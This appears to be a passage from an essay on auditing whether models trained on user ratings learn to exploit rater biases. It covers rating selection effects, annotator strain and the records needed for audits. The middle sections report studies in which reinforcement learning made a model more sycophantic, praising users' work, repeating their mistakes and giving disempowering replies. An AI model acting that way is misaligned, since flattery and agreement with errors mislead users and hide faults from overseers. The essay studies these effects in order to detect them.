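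Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and a way to audit existing models, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare ordinary answers. A company could test the idea directly by having annotators judge some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, in random order, or before and after a randomly assigned batch of distressing content.

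### What ratings leave out

Users choose whether to give ratings. Even Search Arena, which exists to collect votes, received only about half as many votes as conversations. Users of an ordinary chatbot have less reason to rate, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

A change in which users leave ratings can look like exploitation. Suppose 100 users receive a wrong answer. Half of them notice the error, and the other half are misled but satisfied. If 20% of those who notice click thumbs down and 4% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, the company sees ten thumbs down and two thumbs up, an approval rate of 17%. If a friendlier version doubles the share of satisfied users who rate, the approval rate rises to 29%, even though the number of users misled hasn't changed.

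Prompts also change with the model. When a model gets better at programming, people give it harder programming tasks, and when it sounds more sympathetic, they may tell it more about their lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with a risk of disempowerment rose during the year they studied, and increased sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may, for example, have had less reason to rate technical conversations as models made fewer basic mistakes, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

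Live trials avoid part of this problem because the company can assign users to the old or new version at random. The two groups then start with similar users and questions. But their conversations diverge after the first reply, and users still choose which replies to rate. For a cleaner comparison, auditors can run both versions on the same logged prompts and pay raters to judge every answer.

A preference for some feature doesn't show that training exploited it either. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether training did so, using the reward model behind Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when they instead used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy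 was also present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also found mixed results. Users rated risky conversations higher than average, but selecting answers with a standard Anthropic reward model barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. That test used 360 artificial prompts, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it shows that a bias in users' ratings need not reach the model, perhaps because the reward model is also trained on other data.

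A weak preference in the ratings can still affect a trained model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to cause a significant bias towards particular formats. The size of a bias in the ratings is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a trained model, and researchers have to measure that effect separately.

### Records a developer would need

Many audits fail because nobody kept the necessary records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used rated conversations to study trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. A developer who wants to test for exploitation later would need to keep:

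- **The full input and output.** This includes the conversation, the model version, the system's hidden instructions, and any memory or user profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.
- **The details of each rating.** Auditors need to know which reply the user rated, when, and whether the system had asked for a rating. For comparisons, they also need both answers, their positions on the screen and how long each took to load. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adjusts its rankings for loading time as well as for length and formatting.
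- **A random sample of unrated conversations.** Without one, auditors can't tell how the people who rate differ from everyone else.
- **The sources the model used.** Web pages change, so a link may not show what the model read. Developers should keep a copy of the relevant text.
- **Annotators' working conditions.** Useful records include a coded identifier for each annotator, the order of tasks, time spent, breaks, workload and recent exposure to distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available to researchers usually lack most of these.
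- **Trial assignments and later outcomes.** Auditors need to know which users received each version and what a random sample of them reported afterwards.
- **The path from feedback to training.** Developers should record which ratings trained which model, set some aside at random that never enter training, and save the checkpoint from before training began.

The saved checkpoint allows auditors to follow up a suspicious pattern with a before-and-after comparison on the logged prompts.

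These records can reveal illnesses, family conflicts and other private matters, so keeping everything indefinitely would be hard to justify. Developers can limit the risk by asking for consent, keeping only a random sample, removing names and deleting the records after a fixed period. They can also have a language model classify conversations and show researchers only summaries, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues did. But they found that the summaries sometimes misrepresented the conversations, so auditors still need permission to read some transcripts.
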